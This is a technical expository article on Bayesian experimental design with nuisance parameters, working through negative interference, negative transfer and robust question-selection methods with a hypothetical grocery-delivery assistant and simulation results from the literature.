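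The free question removes the nuisance completely, but it isn't the best one for learning θ because people often say yes to free things. Even those with θ = 0 accept half the time. At price 1, people with ψ = 1 accept with probability 0.27 or 0.73, depending on θ. These probabilities are equally far from one half, and this separates the two values of θ well enough to make up for the extra noise from ψ. In Sloman and colleagues' experiment, θ and ψ both had normal priors centred on zero, and the ETIG was highest at x = 0. With those priors, setting x to zero both removes the nuisance and keeps the answers balanced.

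Replacing ψ with its average value of 1.2, instead of summing over ψ, gives the wrong probabilities because the response curve isn't a straight line. At price 2, using the average gives a 0.40 chance that someone with θ = 2 says yes, but the target likelihood is 0.45.

### When the nuisance lasts

The assistant also has to decide whether the nuisance parameter ψ stays the same from one question to the next. A person's mood may change between questions, but their attitude to cost probably lasts for the whole conversation. Sloman and colleagues allow ψ either to stay fixed or to vary from answer to answer, even in a way that depends on what has happened so far.

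If ψ lasts, each answer changes the assistant's beliefs about it, which changes the target likelihood. Suppose the person says no at price 1. If they don't want the service, the assistant expected a no, so the probability that ψ is 3 rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. If they do want it, a no is less expected, and the probability rises to 0.23. A single answer therefore makes θ and ψ dependent in the assistant's beliefs, although they started out independent.

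The assistant should therefore keep a joint distribution over both parameters, even though only one is of interest. After the first no, the target likelihood that someone with θ = 2 would answer yes to the same question falls from 0.69 to 0.62. An assistant that kept using 0.69 would treat a second no as independent evidence against θ = 2, even though the same sensitivity to cost could partly explain both answers.

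A learner that scores a whole sequence of experiments by ETIG may also adapt to the nuisance parameter. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu trained a neural network to choose drug doses for simulated patients. The target was how fast the body absorbs the drug, and the nuisance parameters included how fast it clears the drug. The network gave every patient a similar first dose, then resumed dosing sooner for patients who cleared the drug faster. It adapted to clearance even though its score rewarded only information about absorption, because the best time to measure absorption depends on clearance.

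### What the average hides

The ETIG of 0.144 bits, like the canteen app's scores, depends on the learner's beliefs, so it is correct only if the assistant is right about ψ. José Bernardo published a decision-theoretic justification for expected information gain in 1979, but *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* notes that this justification applies when the real data come from the response model the learner assumed.

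In the service example, the assistant's beliefs about ψ determine which question scores higher. The free question scores 0.129 bits whatever the assistant believes about cost. The question at price 1 scores 0.160 bits if everyone has ψ = 1, but only 0.072 bits if everyone has ψ = 3. The two questions tie when the probability of ψ = 3 is about 0.21. So if the assistant believes that a tenth of people have ψ = 3 when a quarter do, it will ask the question at price 1 even though the free question is better, and its own calculation won't reveal the mistake.

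The target likelihood also describes an average that may not match any actual person. At price 1, it gives someone with θ = 2 a 0.685 chance of saying yes, but the actual chance is 0.731 for nine in ten of these people and 0.269 for the rest. Someone with θ = 0 and ψ = 1 also has a 0.269 chance. At price 1, a person who wants the service but is very sensitive to cost therefore answers exactly like a person who doesn't want it and has an ordinary attitude to cost. Repeating the question would never tell them apart, so the assistant's estimate would rest on its prior belief that the second kind of person is nine times as common. The free question separates them, since the first would say yes 88% of the time and the second 50%.

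Because ETIG averages over everyone the assistant might meet, a question can score well and still mislead the assistant about the unusual tenth, even if the 90/10 split is exactly right. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) distinguishes between conclusions that are valid on average over the nuisance states and conclusions that stay valid in the tail, meaning for the least favourable states. It also uses separate weights for judging validity and precision, so a designer can give rare people extra weight when judging validity without changing how precision is judged. ETIG has only one set of weights for ψ, the learner's own beliefs.

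## How can the highest-scoring question make the estimate worse?

ETIG averages over everyone the assistant might meet, but only one of those people is answering. To measure what a question does to the estimate for that one person, Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023), in *The Fundamental Dilemma of Bayesian Active Meta-learning*, use a quantity that depends on how the person really answers. Write θ* for the person's true preference and q(y | x) for the real probability that they give answer y to question x. The realised target information gain is

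r*(x) = Σ q(y | x) log( p(y | x, θ*) / p(y | x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The ratio equals the learner's probability for θ* after the answer divided by its probability before, so r* is the average change in the log probability that the learner gives to the truth. For the diner who disliked spice but was tired of soup, it was −0.24 bits.

The learner can't calculate r* because θ* and q are unknown. It can calculate the ETIG, which is the average of r* over all combinations of θ and ψ, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each. ETIG is a mutual information, so it is never negative, but r* can be negative for a particular person. Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference when nuisance parameters cause it.

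### The thrifty customer

The table shows r* for each of the four kinds of people in the grocery delivery example.

| Person | Share, according to the assistant | r* at price 0 (bits) | r* at price 1 (bits) | r* at price 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it, normal attitude to cost (θ = 2, ψ = 1) | 45% | 0.145 | 0.202 | 0.149 |
| Wants it, weighs cost heavily (θ = 2, ψ = 3) | 5% | 0.145 | −0.407 | −0.374 |
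| Doesn't want it, normal attitude to cost (θ = 0, ψ = 1) | 45% | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Doesn't want it, weighs cost heavily (θ = 0, ψ = 3) | 5% | 0.113 | 0.429 | 0.305 |
| Weighted average, which is the ETIG | | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.112 |

The assistant asks about price 1 because it has the highest average. That is the worst of the three questions for a thrifty customer, who wants the service but weighs cost heavily and says yes only 27% of the time. A yes raises the assistant's belief in the truth from 0.50 to 0.74, a gain of 0.556 bits, and a no lowers it to 0.29, a loss of 0.761 bits. The average change for this customer is 0.269 × 0.556 − 0.731 × 0.761 = −0.407 bits. The free question would have helped (r* = +0.145 bits) because cost does not affect the answer.

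Misjudging how heavily someone weighs cost doesn't always make the estimate worse. The assistant makes the same error about people who weigh cost heavily and don't want the service, yet it learns more from them than from anyone else. Their concern about cost makes them answer "no" more often, and a "no" correctly suggests that they don't want the service.

### Two prediction errors

The size and sign of r* come from two errors in predicting the person's answers. To see this, multiply and divide by q(y | x) inside the logarithm and split the sum:

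r* = Σ q log( q / p(y | x) ) − Σ q log( q / p(y | x, θ*) ) = D − D_θ*.

Both terms are KL divergences, so neither can be negative. D measures how wrong the learner's overall prediction of the answer is. D_θ* measures how wrong its prediction would be if it knew the person's true preference. A question therefore does harm when knowing the true preference would make the learner worse at predicting the answer.

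The thrifty customer fits this description. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.466 to a yes at price 1. If it knew that the customer wanted the service, it would assign 0.685, which is further from the actual probability of 0.269. In bits, D is 0.118 and D_θ* is 0.525, so the difference is again −0.407.

In Sloman and colleagues' general version of the decomposition, q can also describe a mixture of nuisance values, for instance when the answers come from many customers. If the real mixture among people with preference θ* matches the learner's beliefs, D_θ* is zero and r* equals D, so the question does no harm on average.

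Small errors about the mixture are tolerable in this example. Among people who want the service, r* at price 1 averages 0.141 bits if one in ten weighs cost heavily, as the assistant believes. The average falls to zero when the real share is about a third, and above that share the question makes the estimate worse on average.

### When does a bad prediction guarantee harm?

It might seem obvious from the formula that a larger D_θ* means more harm. But the overall prediction p(y | x) includes the prediction for θ*, so whatever increases D_θ* may increase D as well. Sloman and colleagues separate the two with an upper bound, their Theorem 4.5. When θ has a limited number of possible values, it reads

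r* ≤ (1 − m)(D̃ − D_θ*).

Here m is the probability the learner gives to θ* before asking, and D̃ measures how wrong the prediction would be if the learner ruled out θ* and relied on the alternatives. If the alternatives predict the person's answers better than θ* does, the question must make the estimate worse. The more the learner misjudges people whose preference is θ*, the lower the upper bound on r*.

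The proof uses only one inequality, that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The overall prediction is a weighted average, with weight m on the prediction for θ* and 1 − m on the prediction from the alternatives, so D ≤ m D_θ* + (1 − m) D̃. Subtracting D_θ* from both sides gives the bound. If θ is continuous, every single value has probability zero, so m becomes the probability of a small neighbourhood around θ*. The theorem then also assumes that values in that neighbourhood predict roughly the same answers as θ* does.

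For the thrifty customer, m is 0.5. The only alternative is that the customer doesn't want the service, which predicts a yes with probability 0.247. This is so close to the real probability, 0.269, that D̃ is 0.002 bits. The bound is 0.5 × (0.002 − 0.525), or about −0.26 bits, so harm is certain. The actual r* is even lower, at −0.407.

A positive bound does not guarantee that r* is positive. Suppose half the people who want the service weigh cost heavily, so that only half of those who want it say yes at price 1. The bound is then +0.05 bits, but r* is −0.10.

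The difference D̃ − D_θ* is the average change in the log odds of the truth against all the alternatives together. For the half-and-half group it is +0.11 bits, so a long run of answers from different members of the group would still lead the assistant to the truth, even though the first answer lowers the log probability of the truth on average. For the thrifty customer it is −0.52 bits, so more such answers would take the assistant further from the truth. The 2023 paper calls the threat "extreme" when the learner misjudges people with the true preference more than it misjudges the possible preferences on average, as with the thrifty customer, and "mild" otherwise, as with the half-and-half group.

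### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question usually helps against noise, but at price 1 it can't distinguish the thrifty customer from the more common people with θ = 0 and ψ = 1. If the customer's attitude to cost stays the same and the assistant tracks both parameters, the probability it assigns to the truth settles at 0.1 after many answers, a total loss of 2.3 bits.

An assistant that treats ψ as new with every answer does worse, because the log odds of the truth fall by an average of 0.52 bits per answer. Ten answers would typically lower its belief in the truth from 0.50 to about 0.03, and further answers would lower it towards zero.

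An assistant that rescores its questions wouldn't get stuck at price 1. After one no, the free question has an ETIG of 0.103 bits and price 1 has 0.094, so the assistant would switch to the free question. But the first answer has already lowered its belief in the truth to 0.29. If the customer now says yes to the free service, that belief rises only to 0.42, which is still lower than before the assistant asked anything.

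### How bad can it get?

Sloman and colleagues prove that in some settings the harm has no limit. Their Theorem 4.8 covers nuisance distributions with at least one parameter that can grow without bound. If D_θ* eventually grows faster than D by at least some fixed rate as that parameter increases, then r* can fall below any value. Roughly, this condition means that the overall prediction is more robust to changes in the nuisance than the prediction for θ* is.

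Their example is a linear model with normally distributed noise, where the answer is a number instead of a yes or no:

y = θx₁ + ψx₂ + noise.

Suppose an app asks a diner to rate a dish on an open-ended scale, where 0 is neutral. The rating is the diner's lasting taste for the dish, θ, plus today's mood, ψ, plus noise, so x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Under the app's prior, θ and ψ are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise also has variance 1, so the predicted rating has variance 3, or variance 2 given θ.

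When a rating arrives, the app attributes a third of it to taste, which is right on average because taste accounts for a third of the variance. Suppose the diner likes the dish, with θ* = 1, but is in a bad mood.

| True mood ψ | Average rating | Average estimate of θ | D (bits) | D_θ* (bits) | r* (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| −2 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 1.58 | −1.03 |
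| −4 | −3 | −1.00 | 2.48 | 5.91 | −3.43 |
| −10 | −9 | −3.00 | 19.79 | 36.21 | −16.42 |

Both errors grow with the square of the surprise, but D divides the square by the larger variance, 3, and D_θ* divides it by 2. As the surprise grows, D_θ* therefore eventually exceeds D, however much the diner likes the dish. The question's ETIG is 0.29 bits in every row because it depends only on the variances. The app's variance for θ also falls from 1 to 0.67 whatever the rating, so the app becomes more confident even as its estimate moves away from the truth.

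According to Sloman and colleagues, the theorem implies that for any finite number of further questions, some nuisance distribution would mislead the learner so badly that those questions couldn't correct the error. This means such an error is possible, but not necessarily likely. A mood of −10 is ten standard deviations from the app's expected value, so encountering one would be good reason to doubt the learner's model.

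Ordinary harm doesn't require such an extreme case. In this example, r* turns negative once the mood drops below about −0.73, and the app's own model gives a mood that low a 23% probability.

A single yes/no answer can't do unlimited damage if the learner considers both answers possible for someone with preference θ*. With only two answers,

r* = q(yes) log( p(yes | θ*) / p(yes) ) + q(no) log( p(no | θ*) / p(no) ).

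This is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, so it can't fall below the smaller one, whatever the person's nuisance parameter. For people who want the grocery service, the two numbers at price 1 are +0.556 and −0.761, so the lowest possible r* is −0.761 bits, which only someone who always says no would have. At price 2, the minimum is −0.394 bits. The thrifty customer, who says no 98% of the time at that price, is close to it at −0.374.

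Even with this floor, a single answer can greatly lower the learner's belief in the truth. Suppose the learner is nearly certain how people with a given preference will answer, and assigns the opposite answer a probability of 0.01 for them and 0.5 overall. If someone with that preference gives the opposite answer, the log probability of the truth falls by 5.6 bits, enough to cut a belief of 0.5 to 0.01. The floor also applies to each answer separately, so losses can add up over a conversation.

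### How often does it happen?

Sloman and colleagues looked at how common negative interference is in three simulated settings with no human subjects. In each, they drew 10,000 sets of "true" parameters from the learner's prior and calculated r*.

| Setting | Target parameter | Question | Draws with r* below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One of four coefficients | Highest ETIG among 10,000 candidates | 42% |
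| Preference model | Strength of the preference | Highest ETIG on a grid from −79 to 81 | 25% |
| Gaussian process | How quickly one part of an unknown curve varies | Two fixed neighbouring points | 58% |

The parameters were drawn from the learner's own prior, so the learner was right about the population. It still ended up further from the truth, on average over possible answers, for a large minority of individuals or even a majority. Among these cases, the loss was generally smaller when the learner had given the true nuisance value a higher probability. The percentages show how often r* was negative but don't measure the size of the losses. Over the whole prior, the gains must at least balance the losses, because the average is the ETIG, which can't be negative.

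How much we can conclude from the percentages depends on the details of the three settings. Sloman and colleagues deliberately made the linear model a difficult case. The three inputs that multiply the nuisance coefficients are all close to 10 and rise and fall together, while the target's input is usually close to zero. By the paper's formula, even the best question provides only about a hundredth of a bit of information about the target. With so little information, gains and losses for individuals nearly cancel, so we would expect a share not far below half.

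The preference model is the most relevant to asking people questions, and its result is rather puzzling. ETIG peaks at x = 0, where ψ has no effect, so D_θ* is zero there and r* can't be negative for anyone. The 25% must therefore come from a question slightly away from zero or from errors in the simulation.

The paper's appendix gives the range of the grid but not its spacing. A grid from −79 to 81 in steps of 2 would include −1 and 1 but skip 0. At x = 1, the log odds of a yes are θ − ψ. If θ and ψ have equally wide normal priors, θ − ψ has the opposite sign to θ in exactly a quarter of draws, so the person leans towards the misleading answer. Narrowly missing zero could therefore plausibly explain the whole result, in which case including zero would have avoided the harm. The 25% is better evidence of how quickly the problem appears once ψ has some influence than of how often it would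 affect real users.

In the third setting, the learner models an unknown curve with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The target is a lengthscale, which controls how quickly one component of the curve varies. The nuisance parameters are the lengthscale of the other component and the curve itself. The question was a fixed pair of points, so this result doesn't show what happens when a learner picks the highest-scoring question.

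Sloman and colleagues also warn that the simulation error is probably larger in this setting. That error is likely to inflate the 58%. They estimate p(y | x, θ*) by averaging 100 samples and p(y | x) by averaging 10,000. The logarithm of each estimate is biased downward, and the bias is larger with fewer samples, which pushes the estimated r* down.

### Why the choice of questions matters

Nuisance parameters can also mislead a learner that picks its questions at random. But Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that a learner that chooses its questions relies on its model both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Choosing questions can therefore leave a bias in the estimate that would have cancelled out in a random sample. The paper addresses response models of the wrong form, which is a broader problem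 than wrong beliefs about ψ.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how this happens when a language model compares responses in place of human annotators. For each comparison, let δ be the model's probability of preferring response A minus the human probability, and let X be the difference between the two responses on some feature that people may value. A nonzero average of δX distorts the estimate. This average may be zero on a reference set of comparisons where developers can check the model against human answers, but it changes when a learner selects some kinds of comparison more often than others.

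Suppose the model always overrates the longer response by 10 percentage points, and the feature is how detailed a response is. Let A be the longer response, so δ is always 0.1, and let X be +1 when A is the more detailed response and −1 when it is the less detailed one. If each case makes up half the reference set, δX averages zero and the bias towards length doesn't affect the estimated value of detail. If the learner finds the first case more informative and selects it 80% of the time, δX averages 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, so part of the bias towards length counts as evidence that people value detail.

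The bias is the nuisance parameter here, and Du and colleagues show that the same quantity determines both how strongly it distorts the estimate and how much information the learner loses by having to estimate it. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses, they tested a selection rule that accounts for this information loss. Compared with a rule that scored comparisons as if the bias were known, it reduced a proxy for the loss from acting on the learned preferences by 29.1% on average. Unlike the weaker rule, ETIG averages over the nuisance parameter, so the result shows the effect of ignoring uncertainty about the bias when choosing questions, but not how often ETIG itself does harm.

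### Carrying the mistake into the next setting

Negative transfer means learning in one setting makes performance worse in another. Negative interference can cause it when the target is what stays the same about a person across settings and the nuisance is specific to the current setting.

Suppose the thrifty customer's employer offers to pay for grocery delivery, so cost no longer matters. The customer would accept with probability 0.88. The assistant would have predicted 0.69 before asking anything, but it predicts 0.61 after the customer says no once at price 1, and 0.54 after many answers at price 1. It would have predicted this customer's choice in the new setting more accurately if it had never asked.

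Nothing in the original setting reveals the mistake, because the assistant's predictions there improve. After the first no, its predicted probability of a yes at price 1 falls from 0.47 to 0.35, closer to the real 0.27, and with enough repetition it becomes exactly right. The assistant's explanation fits the answers, but it attributes the effect of cost to the preference. As Sloman and colleagues note, the learner has no access to r*, so it discovers the mistake only when it uses its estimate in a new setting and predicts badly.

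*Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) examines the same problem in medical data. A learner must predict how well a treatment will work for a new patient from the records of earlier ones. The effect of the treatment carries over, but the quality of care at each clinic and each patient's adherence to the treatment don't. The paper adapts the upper bound on r* to this case and traces negative transfer to wrong beliefs about the conditions behind the earlier records. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary Bayesian learner was at risk only when the treatment varied with quality of care in those records.

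Collecting data in the new setting won't necessarily correct the mistake either. *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning* (2021) analyses a simple case with two coins, where a learner uses flips of one coin to help predict the other. If its prior is wrong about how the coins are related, the first coin's flips can lead it to misestimate the second coin's bias, even after it has seen many flips of the second. Its total excess loss over n predictions then grows at least in proportion to n, whereas without the first coin's data it would have grown no faster than the logarithm of n.

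## Should the learner ask about the preference or about what distorts the answers?

The grocery assistant misread the thrifty customer's refusals because it was wrong about how much cost mattered to them. One remedy is to ask some questions about ψ, the customer's attitude to cost, and return to θ, how much they want the service, once the assistant can interpret the answers properly. But every question about cost uses time and patience that could have gone to asking about the preference. Sloman and colleagues call this the active learner's dilemma.

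### Two kinds of information in one answer

Expected likelihood information gain (ELIG), the information about ψ once θ is known, is the difference between EIG and ETIG. To see why, split the evidence in an answer into two factors:

p(y | θ, ψ) / p(y) = [ p(y | θ) / p(y) ] × [ p(y | θ, ψ) / p(y | θ) ].

Taking logarithms of both sides and averaging over the learner's beliefs gives EIG = ETIG + ELIG, which is the chain rule for mutual information. ETIG comes from the first factor on the right and ELIG from the second.

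| Price x | ETIG (bits) | ELIG (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.129 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.041 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.048 | 0.160 |

A learner asks about price 1 to learn the preference and about price 2 to learn about cost. The conflict is sharper in the three settings that Sloman and colleagues simulated. In their preference model, ETIG is highest at x = 0 and ELIG is highest far from it. In their linear model, ETIG is highest with a large input for the target and small inputs for the nuisances, and ELIG is highest with the opposite. When the learner is studying an unknown curve, ETIG is highest close to the existing data and ELIG is highest far away.

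If ψ stays fixed, ELIG is also the average of D_θ*, the error the learner would make in predicting a person's answers if it knew only their true preference. This is the error that makes r*, the realised gain, negative. So if the response model is correct, a question with an ELIG of zero can't harm anyone's estimate. When ELIG is high, the learner can learn about the nuisance but also risks being misled by it.

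With the thrifty customer at price 1, the log probability that the assistant gives to the true combination of θ and ψ rises by 0.118 bits on average. This is a 0.525-bit gain about cost, given the true preference, minus a 0.407-bit loss about the preference itself.

### Two questions to spend

Price questions are a poor way to identify thrifty customers. A refusal at price 2 raises the probability that a customer weighs cost heavily (ψ = 3) from 0.10 to only 0.14, because people who don't want the service also refuse. Even ten refusals in a row would raise it only to 0.42.

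Suppose the assistant can also ask directly whether the customer usually looks for the cheapest option, and that 90% of people with ψ = 3 and 10% of people with ψ = 1 answer yes. The answer depends only on ψ, so the question has an ETIG of zero and an ELIG of 0.211 bits. A learner that maximises ETIG one question at a time would never start with this question.

The table compares three ways to use a budget of two questions. The assistant tracks both parameters throughout, and the customer's attitude to cost doesn't change.

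| Plan | Average information about θ (bits) | Average change for a thrifty customer who wants the service (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ETIG each time | 0.254 | −0.297 |
| Ask about cost, then highest ETIG | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Ask the free question twice | 0.238 | 0.258 |

The assistant can first ask whether the customer looks for the cheapest option. If the customer says yes, the assistant switches to the free question, and otherwise it asks about price 1. Asking about cost first protects most thrifty customers, but it still harms the one in ten who denies caring about cost. The assistant also learns 40% less about preferences on average.

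Knowing ψ for certain would raise the average information from the assistant's next question about θ only from 0.144 to 0.157 bits. The gain is small because most customers are ordinary and the assistant already interprets their answers well. The case for asking about cost depends on the unusual customers and on the possibility that there are more of them than the assistant thinks. A learner that maximizes only its own expected average has little reason to protect them.

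The balance would change with a longer conversation, a less lopsided mix of customers, or a nuisance that hides the preference more thoroughly. It also depends on whether ψ lasts. Knowing that someone is in a bad mood today helps interpret today's answers, but not next week's.

### Does learning about the nuisance reduce the harm?

Sloman and colleagues argue that accurate beliefs about the nuisance are critical to reducing negative interference, citing their Theorem 4.11 as support. They consider replacing a fraction w of the learner's beliefs about ψ, for people with the true preference, with the correct distribution. They show that when there is negative interference, a lower bound on D_θ* falls as w rises.

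A falling lower bound is weak evidence, since the error itself could stay well above it. There is also a problem with the bound, which is

D_θ* ≥ −log( w + (1 − w)S ),

where S is the sum of the probabilities that the learner, knowing θ*, would assign to the answers the person might actually give. The proof says that S is below 1 whenever there is negative interference. The thrifty customer is a counterexample. They might say yes or no, the assistant's probabilities for these answers are 0.685 and 0.315, and S is exactly 1. The bound is then −log 1, or zero, whatever the value of w. The same happens with any yes/no question to which the person might give either answer.

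The conclusion about D_θ* is nevertheless right, and a simpler argument proves it. KL divergence is convex, so the error of a mixture of two predictions is at most the weighted average of their separate errors. The correct prediction has no error, which gives

D_θ*(w) ≤ (1 − w) D_θ*(0).

Halving the mistake in the beliefs therefore at least halves D_θ*. For the thrifty customer at price 1, D_θ* falls from 0.525 bits to 0.131. When the beliefs are correct, D_θ* is zero and r* can't be negative.

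Improving the learner's beliefs can lower r*, because it also changes the overall prediction. For an ordinary customer who wants the service, r* at price 1 is 0.202 bits when the assistant thinks that one person in ten weighs cost heavily. If the assistant becomes certain, correctly, that this customer doesn't, r* drops to 0.160 bits. An assistant that allows for thrifty customers attributes a refusal partly to thrift, so it counts the refusal less heavily against θ = 2 than an assistant that has ruled thrift out.

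For yes/no questions there is some reassurance. If the correction applies only to people with the true preference, as in the theorem, r* rises with every step for as long as it is negative. (As a function of the predicted probability of a yes, r* has a single peak, and the prediction can't reach that peak until r* is at least zero.)

But the steps may have to be large. Suppose the assistant gradually comes to believe the thrifty customer weighs cost heavily, whether or not they want the service.

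| Probability that ψ = 3 | r* at price 1 (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.407 |
| 0.50 | −0.148 |
| 0.85 | about 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.057 |

The assistant has to be about 85% sure that the customer is careful with money before the question stops doing harm. A single yes to the direct question about cost leaves that probability at 50%.

### The oracle and the diagnostic

The 2023 version of Sloman and colleagues' paper tested the value of nuisance questions in simulations. A greedy learner chose every question by ETIG. An oracle, which knew the true parameters, switched to nuisance questions when the next question threatened to mislead it. The simulations used the linear and preference models at three levels of threat, with 200 runs per condition. After each question, the researchers recorded the log probability that the learner gave to the true target.

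They concluded that identifying the nuisance protects against negative transfer. But no real learner can copy the oracle, because a learner that knew the true preference would have no reason to ask anything. The simulations test whether switching would help a learner that knew when to switch. The paper says that resolving the dilemma "still remains an open problem".

The researchers also hand-picked the true parameters. For the extreme-threat condition, they drew 10,000 people from the learner's prior and used the one with the lowest r*. In the preference model, this person's ψ was −3.18, more than three standard deviations from the average, and fewer than one person in 500 would be that unusual. The mild-threat case is a better guide to what a learner would normally face because its ψ of −0.91 is quite ordinary.

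The same work suggests a check that a real learner could run before asking anything. The learner draws many combinations of θ and ψ from its prior and treats each in turn as the truth. For each one, it calculates r* for the question with the highest ETIG and compares this with the best r* among all available questions. If the question with the highest ETIG often has a negative r* while other questions do not, there is a safer choice.

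In the service example, the diagnostic would show that price 1 harms 5% of people and the free question harms nobody, but not whether the current customer belongs to the 5%. It also draws its imaginary people from the learner's prior, so if a quarter of real customers weigh cost heavily but the share in the prior is a tenth, the diagnostic will understate the danger. It is therefore more useful for comparing questions than for estimating how much harm to expect.

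### Scores that give the nuisance some weight

Maximising EIG counts information about both the preference and what distorts the answers. Sloman and colleagues trace this approach to the statistician David Borth, who proposed it in 1975 for experiments meant both to choose between models and to estimate their parameters. The approach needs no switching rule, but it weights a bit about the nuisance and a bit about the preference equally.

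In the service example, EIG offers no protection if the assistant can ask only about prices, because EIG also picks price 1. If the assistant can ask directly about cost, EIG picks that question first, with 0.211 bits against 0.185, which happens to help the thrifty customer. But EIG would also favour questions about any other uncertain nuisance, even if that nuisance hardly affects later answers, and questions about a nuisance with many possible values could use up the whole budget.

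Another option is to alternate between the scores. Cavagnaro and colleagues did something similar in a 2016 study of how people discount delayed rewards, in which the learner alternated between finding out which model was right and estimating the models' parameters. Alternating guarantees that some questions are about the target, but on a fixed schedule the learner will sometimes ask about the nuisance when it poses no threat.

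Sloman and colleagues would rather the learner switch to nuisance questions when the risk of negative transfer is high. They suggest several rules for when to switch but test none of them. The learner could occasionally ask a nuisance question at random, use a score designed for the worst case, or use a credible lower bound, which is a value that r* exceeds for most of the people the learner considers possible.

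The lower bound is sensitive to what "most" means. If the assistant ignores the worst-affected 10% of people, the bound is 0.116 bits for price 1 and 0.113 for the free question, so price 1 still looks slightly better. If it ignores only the worst-affected 4%, the bound for price 1 drops to −0.407, and the free question is clearly better. Information scores can't determine how rare a person must be for the learner to ignore them, so the designer has to decide.

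### Being cautious instead of asking more

A learner can also guard against a wrong prior without asking about the nuisance. In *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, Go and Isaac (2022) score each experiment by its information gain under the least favourable prior within a chosen KL divergence ε of the original. They approximate this worst case with a formula that reuses the samples from an ordinary EIG calculation, so it adds little computation.

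Their example is a doctor choosing between two blood tests for a condition that a patient has with probability 0.5. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of the patients who don't have it. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. Both tests have an EIG of about 0.31 bits, but A becomes less informative than B if the condition is slightly less likely than the doctor thinks, so a cautious doctor chooses B.

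Sloman and colleagues point out that this score guards against wrong beliefs about the target, not the nuisance. That is the wrong protection for the grocery assistant. The question at price 1 yields an average of 0.141 bits from people who want the service and 0.147 from people who don't. The free question yields 0.145 and 0.113, respectively. An assistant that guards only against errors in its prior for θ will therefore treat the free question as riskier and ask the thrifty customer about price 1.

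The choice changes if the mix of nuisance values can also vary in the worst case. If the assistant considers every nearby mix of the four kinds of people, the free question has the better worst case once the share of thrifty customers who want the service can rise from 5% to a little over 7%. Go and Isaac give a formula that also allows for errors in the response model, but they call it even more conservative and don't explore it.

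*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* does allow for errors in both the prior and the response model. It treats the choice of question as a game against an adversary who can distort the whole model within a limited budget. The best defence turns out to involve a change to Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α.

The designer sets the exponent α between 0 and 1 according to how much they trust the model. When α is 1, the learner uses the ordinary rule, and when α is near 0, it almost ignores the answers.

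The paper tested this approach on a simulated comparison of two options with 100 participants, whose responses varied more than the model assumed. The average error in the estimates was 0.106 with α = 1, 0.071 with α = 0.147, and 0.120 with α = 0.011, so too much caution was worse than none. The designer has to choose α before seeing the data. Barlas and colleagues use a related score, the Gibbs expected information gain, and report that it does about as well as the standard method when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong. On the same simulated comparison, its error was 0.076 at α = 0.147.

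For the thrifty customer, this kind of caution reduces the damage, but the assistant's belief still moves away from the truth. Raising the likelihood to the power α multiplies every change in the log odds by α. With α = 0.5, a refusal at price 1 lowers the assistant's belief in the truth from 0.50 to 0.39 instead of 0.29, and r* improves from −0.407 to −0.168 bits. The assistant also learns less from everyone else, and the average gain falls from 0.144 bits to 0.110.

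A broader prior for the nuisance involves a similar trade-off. Suppose that, in the example where a diner's mood affects her rating of a dish, the app assumes that mood has a variance of 9 instead of 1. For a diner who likes the dish but has a mood of −4, r* improves from −3.43 bits to −0.50, because the app now attributes most of the low rating to mood. But the question's ETIG falls by about three quarters, from 0.29 bits to 0.07.

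A hierarchical prior is meant to keep that drawback from being permanent by having the learner estimate the spread of moods, or the share of thrifty customers, from many people. Some methods for learning across tasks already estimate a distribution for the parameters that vary between tasks. This should help when the learner is wrong about the population, but it needs data from enough people, and those people must resemble the next one. The learner can still misjudge an unusual individual, as the grocery assistant misread this customer even though it was right about how common thrifty customers were.

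### Questions the nuisance can't touch

The free question avoids the problem, however wrong the assistant's beliefs about cost are. In the service example, its ETIG is only 0.015 bits lower than that of price 1. Giving up that much to avoid a possible loss of 0.407 bits seems clearly worthwhile here.

Such questions may not exist, or may reveal little about the preference when they do. The designer also has to know that the nuisance does not affect the answers. Setting the price to zero removes the effect of cost, but a customer may still be distracted or misread the offer. Laboratory researchers can sometimes remove a nuisance by controlling the conditions, an option that Sloman and colleagues mention but do not analyze.

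Their own preference experiment probably lacked a question of this kind. According to the 2023 appendix, they shifted the range of questions by one unit because two questions could tie for the highest ETIG when only one of them caused negative transfer. A question at zero would have had a higher ETIG than any other, so a tie suggests that zero wasn't among the options. If the best available question was about three units from zero, that would explain the 25% rate of negative interference under the priors they used.

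When the answers already exist, a learner can't choose safer questions, but it can give some answers less weight. Sloman and colleagues' later work on transfer learning proposes a method called PROMPT for predicting outcomes in a new setting. It uses a "relevance function" to weight each old observation when estimating the shared parameter, and requires no prior for the nuisance parameters behind the old data. The learner gets its information about the new setting separately, for example from someone's opinion of the quality of care at a new hospital.

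The paper demonstrates PROMPT on two synthetic examples and a dataset about smoking. According to its theory, the threat of negative transfer depends on the relevance function, not on how informative the separate information is, which is useful if the learner has only a vague opinion. For the grocery assistant, a good relevance function would give more weight to answers about free or cheap services and less to refusals at high prices. The assistant would then need to know which answers thrift could have distorted, rather than how many customers are thrifty.

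## When does learning the preference fail to improve the later decision?

A customer sees only what the assistant recommends, and the assistant can assign a higher probability to the customer's true preference yet make the same recommendation or even a worse one.

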